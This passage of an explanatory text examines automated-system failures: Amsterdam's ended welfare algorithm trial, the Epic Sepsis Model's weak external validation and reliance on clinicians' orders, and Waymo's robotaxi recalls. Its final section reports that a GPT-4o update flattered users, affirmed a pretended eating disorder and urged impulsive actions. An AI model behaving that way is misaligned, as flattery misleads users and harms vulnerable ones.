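Others think that the process worked. The city published what it was doing, measured bias before and during the trial, and ended it after a few months, whereas the childcare benefits scandal lasted six years. On this view, Amsterdam shows the value of open testing, and stopping such tests would be a mistake. The city government did not turn against algorithms in general. In October 2023, Gemeente Amsterdam (2023) had written that giving them up completely was neither possible nor desirable, citing cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking.

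Dutch regulators have since taken a position closer to the second view. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, describes advice from the national data protection authority that would let public bodies profile people without a specific law if they meet five conditions. The conditions include checking for discrimination both beforehand and periodically, and having a person make a meaningful judgement before the profiling affects a citizen. Çapkurt, who is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, considers the advice questionable because European human rights law imposes further requirements.

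The evidence from the trial supports stopping this model. The model had not met its aims, and keeping it would have exposed applicants to needless investigations for an unproven benefit. The trial is much weaker evidence that no such model could ever work, since developers can fix a badly chosen threshold and an unrepresentative training set. De Zwart's objection does not depend on the results, though. He doubts that a government should use data about people's past to judge what they will do, and he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply.

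Stopping the trial also returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called it "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, who had opposed the algorithm from the start, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

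## A sepsis alarm that performed worse in hospitals than its developer reported

Amsterdam's model looked fair on old data but failed with new applicants. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, had a similar problem. Its maker, Epic Systems, reported good accuracy, but researchers found much lower accuracy when they tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied training data.

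Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves the chance of survival. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But doctors can easily miss the early signs. Karandeep Singh, who helped to test Epic's model, says that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

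### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic sells software that hospital staff use to record test results, orders and notes. Its records cover 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The sepsis model runs inside that software. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the patient's latest data, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures.

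The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input $x$ by a weight $b$, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Each hospital then chose its own threshold for alerts. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

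### The test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not, and it missed the other 44 with sepsis. Its benefit was smaller than even these figures suggest, because an alarm can only help patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 17 of the 22 patients it caught. They also did so for 60% of those it missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis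 prediction model*. That leaves about 22 patients per 1,000 stays who did not get antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 5 of them.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

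Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". This is a fair point, since an alarm is meant to find such patients. But the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays to find them, or 38 stays for each patient found. Checking 38 patients to treat one sooner could be worthwhile if the checks were quick and staff kept doing them. Staff who receive many false alarms may stop responding to any, a problem known as alert fatigue. Healthcare Innovation reports that if staff responded to every alert, they would make 109 checks to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

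### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. If a patient met the clinical criteria at 10 a.m., the model raised an alert at 1 p.m. and a doctor ordered antibiotics at 2 p.m., the alert would be an hour early by Epic's definition but three hours late by Michigan's. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considers its definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

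The model's performance also varied with the patients a hospital treated. Researchers later compared it at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, probably because very ill patients without sepsis have many of the same abnormal readings as patients with it. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, also found that the model missed too many cases in two county emergency departments.

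Hospitals also record the same facts differently, which is a form of distribution shift even when the patients are alike. Pew describes software that searched medical records for lung cancer patients with certain mutations. It worked well in Washington state but considerably worse in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer.

### Alerts that repeat a doctor's suspicion

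The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's score is 3 and an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.1. The order multiplies the odds by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, which raises the score to 8.5. That is above the threshold of 6, so the doctor's own order triggers the warning. The X-ray model that recognised collapsed lungs by their chest drains had much the same fault.

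Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the model's performance varied when they changed only which of its scores they counted. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria.

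| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis, so timing alone can change the AUC by more than the difference between Epic's figure and Michigan's. The model did no better than guessing in the last row, which is the closest to the alarm's purpose.

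Clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, which reaches the model through their orders, explains only part of the drop. The model also has less data early in a stay. Records held a median of 22 orders before the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from the task becoming harder, and the rest from inputs that reveal what clinicians think.

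The scoring method may also have understated the model's performance. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores. A patient without sepsis who stayed for the typical 86 hours and received none of those orders would have had more than 250. That difference could push an AUC below 0.5 even if the model were no worse than chance. The result is still strong evidence that the first version gave Michigan's doctors little warning they did not already have.

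### More alerts from fewer patients

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case. The average daily number of hospital patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital switched the alerts off.

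Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert to only 14%, even if all 953 alerts had remained. The rest of the increase must have come from the sicker patients who replaced the healthier ones.

The researchers did not test whether the extra alerts were accurate. Kamran and colleagues cite other work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19 but produced far more alerts for those with it. If so, the ranking was still about as good as before, but the old alert threshold was no longer workable. Even a correct alert might have been little use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not treat the virus that causes COVID-19.

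### The second version

Epic told Pew that the Michigan researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. In 2022 it released a second version, and STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic recommended training this version on a hospital's own data before clinical use. The company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, did not exist when Epic developed the first version. The new model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

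Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, a large improvement where the first version had been weakest. They found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed how common sepsis was in each group.

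False alerts remain the main problem. The researchers set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of cases. The required score was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Among 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model would catch about 25 of 41 sepsis cases and wrongly flag about 165 patients. Among the same number at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where more of the cases began in the emergency department, it would catch 11 of 18 and wrongly flag about 43.

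These figures count each encounter once, but staff receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per individual score for the second version, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for some hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

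The test also left out some of the patients who most needed a warning. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a basic blood count was not yet available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Their version of the Sepsis-3 definition also required a culture and antibiotics, so it did not count patients whose sepsis went untreated.

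The new label may still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. People reading a written case know to look for something, so doctors on a busy ward would probably act later. At the four health systems, the second version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

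Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The 2021 result therefore no longer describes Epic's best product, but it is still relevant to many patients.

### From earlier alerts to better outcomes

A sepsis alarm helps patients only if staff act on it, and even a mediocre one can help if it speeds up treatment. After the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first version did not shorten the time to antibiotics. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, published in 2022, in which sending sepsis alerts to both doctors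 and pharmacists got antibiotics to patients sooner. The pharmacists may explain the difference, because an alert can prompt them to prepare the drug even when the doctor learns nothing new from it.

Other sepsis alarms have been associated with fewer deaths. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) highlights research on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if confirmation took longer. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but prompt confirmation may also reflect better staffing. At the University of California, San Diego, sepsis mortality fell after two emergency departments introduced a model called COMPOSER. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could have contributed.

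The first version of Epic's alarm did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Pew. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that the FDA has now cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of the Johns Hopkins work. The four-system study of Epic's second version did not measure whether patients were less likely to die.

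## Driverless taxis in scenes their software did not handle

A hospital alarm loses accuracy when its patients differ from those in the training data. Driverless taxis have the same problem, because test drives cannot include everything that happens on a street. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it issued five safety recalls, and California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. In the same period, Waymo reported that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

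### From sensors to steering

A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its software first works out what is around the car, such as a bus, a cyclist or a row of cones. It then predicts where each moving object will go over the next few seconds. Finally, a planning program compares possible paths and picks one. A planner can do this by adding up penalties. In simplified form, the cost of a path $\tau$ is

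$$J(\tau) = w_1(\text{collision risk}) + w_2(\text{rules broken}) + w_3(\text{others obstructed}) + w_4(\text{delay})$$

and the car takes the path with the lowest total. Developers set the weights $w$ by hand or through training. A car can therefore recognise a hazard correctly and still drive into it, if a prediction is wrong or the weights rank another concern higher.

When the software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes this help as information or advice from a person in another location. The car still does the driving. Waymo classes its system as Level 4, which means the car must handle everything within its operational design domain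 and bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue.

*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, lists weather, place, time of day and road features among the conditions that can limit that domain. A company can therefore respond to a failure by improving the software or by narrowing the domain, and Waymo has done both.

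### Five recalls in twelve months

A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect. If the defect is in the software, the company can send out an update without bringing any cars to a garage.

| Month | Recall number | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Moved off before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | Update completed 17 November 2025 |
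| April 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Update completed 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway trips while Waymo develops a remedy |
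| November 2026 | 26E087 | 4,488 | Moved off against a police officer's hand signal | Update completed 6 November 2026 |

The first three counts come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. For November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles and quotes details from the new recall documents. The Machine Record, an online register of such incidents, cites a press report of 3,871. This lower number was probably carried over from the June recall, because it matches that figure exactly and the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recalls also cover the sixth. The recalls mostly concern the same cars, so adding the counts together would count many cars more than once.

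### A car that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped for such a bus, and then drove around its front while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency judged that similar cases had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

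NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove off to clear the road.

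A change to the software's predictions can make a car pass a stopped bus even if the penalties stay the same. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for passing a stopped bus and 8 for obstructing one. If the software estimates a 10% chance that the car is obstructing the bus, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.8 points, which is less than 5, so the car waits. If new software estimates a 70% chance, the expected penalty rises to 5.6 points and the car goes. Waymo's fix changed the priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranked staying stopped for a school bus.

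Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the September incident an "edge case", according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The term fits poorly, because school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, but the traffic rule is unusual. Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a stop sign on the side of a bus means something quite different from one on a post. He would expect a system that learns to drive from examples to struggle with such rare rules, though he doesn't claim that this caused the incidents.

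### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but nobody crashed.

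The software identified the right question and kept the car stopped until the assistant answered. The assistant, who was supposed to prevent mistakes, gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. Police reviewers sometimes make the reverse error, accepting a face match from software too readily. The NTSB has published only preliminary facts and has not determined the probable cause, so it is unknown whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly.

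Even a reliable assistant's answer may not justify driving on. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

Waiting would delay the car by only seconds, whereas a wrong decision could kill a child. A second check would make sense whenever a remote assistant's answer contradicts strong evidence from the sensors. In its letter of 3 December, more than a month before the Austin incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistants played around school buses and what criteria they used for letting a car proceed.

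### Why the violations continued after the fix

Waymo finished installing the school-bus update on 17 November 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December, Austin's school district had issued a twentieth citation, for an incident that happened after the update. Further incidents followed on 12 and 14 January.

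In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. It did so because most of the incidents found in the first investigation happened after the update was complete, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. The agency has not yet identified the causes of the later incidents.

The most likely explanation is that the update removed only one cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the August software, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin and Atlanta districts had counted 26 incidents by early December. Some of the others may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. However, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates Atlanta's six cases from May onwards, so the August software can't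 have caused all of them. A change to the planner's priorities also couldn't prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer.

Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was longer, the fleet was growing, and people had begun to look for violations, so the count does not show that the cars got worse. In a statement in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have worked where the first did not. But a lack of citations is an imperfect sign of good driving. Waymo found the first event it traced to the August software through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

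Koopman also estimates that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, a figure he calls back-of-the-envelope and one that contradicts the company's claim. Settling the question would require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and how often they waited. NHTSA asked the company for the number of encounters.

The absence of injuries is not strong evidence that passing a bus is safe. If a car has a probability $p$ of hitting someone on each pass, the chance of 26 passes without a collision is $(1-p)^{26}$, which is above 5% for any $p$ up to about 11%. The true risk is surely much lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians, but 26 passes are too few to show that.

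### Floodwater and dark traffic lights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down is a reasonable response to many hazards, including a puddle, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

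Waymo had no complete software fix, so it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This works only if the company can predict which roads will flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, after those limits took effect, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

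Stopping is not always safe either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled at once. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but dozens can block junctions that other drivers and fire engines need. A power cut also sharply increases demand for remote assistance, because many cars meet dark traffic lights at the same time. As an invented example, suppose 500 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. About four assistants working constantly could cope. If dark lights mean each car needs help every six minutes, the same fleet needs more than 80 assistants. This example does not establish what stopped the cars in San Francisco, but it shows why a fallback that works for isolated problems can fail in a citywide one.

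### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Freeway vehicles move in the same direction and there are few pedestrians, but mistakes happen at much higher speeds, and construction crews work close to the traffic.

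The first known failures involved construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. In Phoenix, one car drove past signs closing a ramp on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved its information about closures and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, and Waymo stopped freeway service again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the second case, the car would have entered a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

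The update made cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed cars that might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistants could do if a car entered a zone. The cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing. According to Rivers, eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

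Two events in early November led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic so workers could clear debris. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the car's path with their vehicles.

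Officers make such a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he saw. He still slowed down and stayed behind it, because he knew enough about the role of police to guess that they did not want to be passed. The Waymo's sensors evidently detected the patrol cars well enough for the car to steer around them, but the car did not respond to the purpose of the manoeuvre. The failure therefore involved human context as well as novel circumstances.

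California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued its order on 11 November and announced it on the 17th, barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The company can continue tests with a specialist behind the wheel. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective measures. The ban has no end date, and The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department as requiring Waymo to show "effective corrective actions" before the ban is lifted. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, but its service on ordinary streets continued.

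### An officer hidden from view

The second November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report from Austin that month, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, appears to describe the same event. It lists a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries.

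A human driver knows that an instruction to stop still applies when a lorry hides the person who gave it. Developers have to build this rule into software or supply enough examples for the system to learn it. A program that determines its options mainly from current sensor data can follow every visible signal and still disregard the instruction once the person is hidden. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash.

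### Why rare scenes keep arriving

Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, a figure that Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* also gave in the spring. If a certain scene occurs on one trip in a million, the expected number of encounters is

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.5 \text{ a week}$$

or about one every two weeks. A person who makes two trips a day would have less than a 4% chance of meeting that scene in 50 years of driving. If the fleet made ten times as many trips, it would meet the scene about five times a week.

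There are also many kinds of rare scene. If a thousand kinds each occur on one trip in a million, roughly one trip in a thousand contains one of them. That is about 500 trips every week, each involving something most drivers will never see.

Testing can't easily find these scenes in advance. A company would need about three million trips, or six weeks of Waymo's entire service, to have a 95% chance of encountering a scene that occurs once in a million trips. One example would also do little to change a learned system, because it barely affects the average loss. Engineers can produce more examples by staging or simulating the scene many times, but only if someone has thought of it.

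This arithmetic applies better to some incidents than to others. Officers rarely disappear behind passing traffic at the wrong moment, but school buses and freeway construction are routine, even if each layout of cones is slightly different, and Waymo could have tested for them extensively before launch.

### One program in thousands of cars

Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, whereas every car in a fleet runs much the same program, so the cars tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a confusing row of cones misleads 5% of drivers. If seven drivers pass it, 0.35 will go wrong on average, and the chance that all seven do is less than one in a billion. If a program instead mishandles 5% of cone layouts, the average over many layouts is still 0.35 errors for every seven cars, but all seven cars go wrong at one layout in 20 and none do at the others.

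Waymo's incidents clustered in roughly this way, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 5 November. The clustering was looser than in the example because cars approach the same cones at different speeds and in different traffic. Similarly, when employers shared one hiring vendor, applicants who failed one company's test were more likely to fail another's.

A shared program also spreads corrections and new faults quickly. Engineers can repair thousands of cars with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers. But the August 2025 release spread the school-bus fault to the whole fleet within weeks. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, and the fix was complete eight weeks later, on 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Koopman reports that only 2% of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus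 cameras offended again. A citation has no such immediate effect on the fleet, because engineers must first find the cause and change the software.

Human errors are not fully independent either. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus within moments of each other, and some may have copied the car in front. The Waymo had stopped before any of them passed. This incident alone is poor evidence that the Waymo drove worse than they did.

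### What the crash comparisons measure

Waymo publishes its own comparisons with human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the company's figures as 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, in the cities where it operates. Peña's figure of "12 times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes is the same claim, since one-twelfth is about 8%. By the spring of 2026, the company claimed a factor of 13 over 170 million miles, and Rivers cites a later claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

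NPR says that outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the company had also put many more cars on the road. The gap between Waymo and human drivers is large enough that modest flaws in the comparison are unlikely to erase it.

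The comparison depends on the choice of human benchmark. Average human driving includes drunk drivers, bad weather and roads that Waymo's cars avoid. Waymo drove its first 100 million miles before it offered freeway rides to the public, so the early record is weak evidence about freeways. The record also combines many software versions. As Koopman argues, if the school-bus violations were new in autumn 2025, safe miles driven with earlier software did not predict how the later version would behave.

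The crash rate leaves out the school-bus citations and the closed-lane incidents because they involved no collisions. Even if such errors began to cause injuries, they could remain a small part of a much better overall safety record.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 3.99 | 0.30 |
| Rare scenes | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **4.00** | **0.40** |

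The fleet has 90% fewer injury crashes overall but ten times as many in rare scenes. A passenger choosing a taxi should care most about the overall figure, while a highway worker behind a row of cones has reason to care more about the figure for rare scenes.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows that the choice of benchmark can also affect how a single crash is judged. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports the company's account that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Such braking would have removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy. But Waymo's comparison with a human driver starts when the child comes into view. NHTSA is investigating whether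 the car should already have been driving more cautiously, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

One reader of Koopman's article objected that a net reduction in deaths and injuries may be worth some new errors in rare cases. That is a serious argument against banning the cars entirely, but regulators and companies can restrict them only where they perform badly. California did this when it closed freeways to the taxis and left ordinary streets open. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and the company refused. Those hours cover about a third of the day, and if Waymo's crash figures are right, replacing its trips with human drivers would have made those trips less safe. Koopman mentions a less restrictive option, which was to use the online tracking services for school buses to route the taxis around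 them.

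## A ChatGPT update that rewarded flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise of them. ChatGPT failed in everyday conversations, unlike Waymo's cars, which failed in scenes their software handled badly. The update was an improvement by the measures OpenAI had chosen.

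Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI admits mistakes in both, but outsiders can't rerun the training to check its explanation.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of extravagant praise. One wrote in a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, though nobody has verified that complaint. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

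By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

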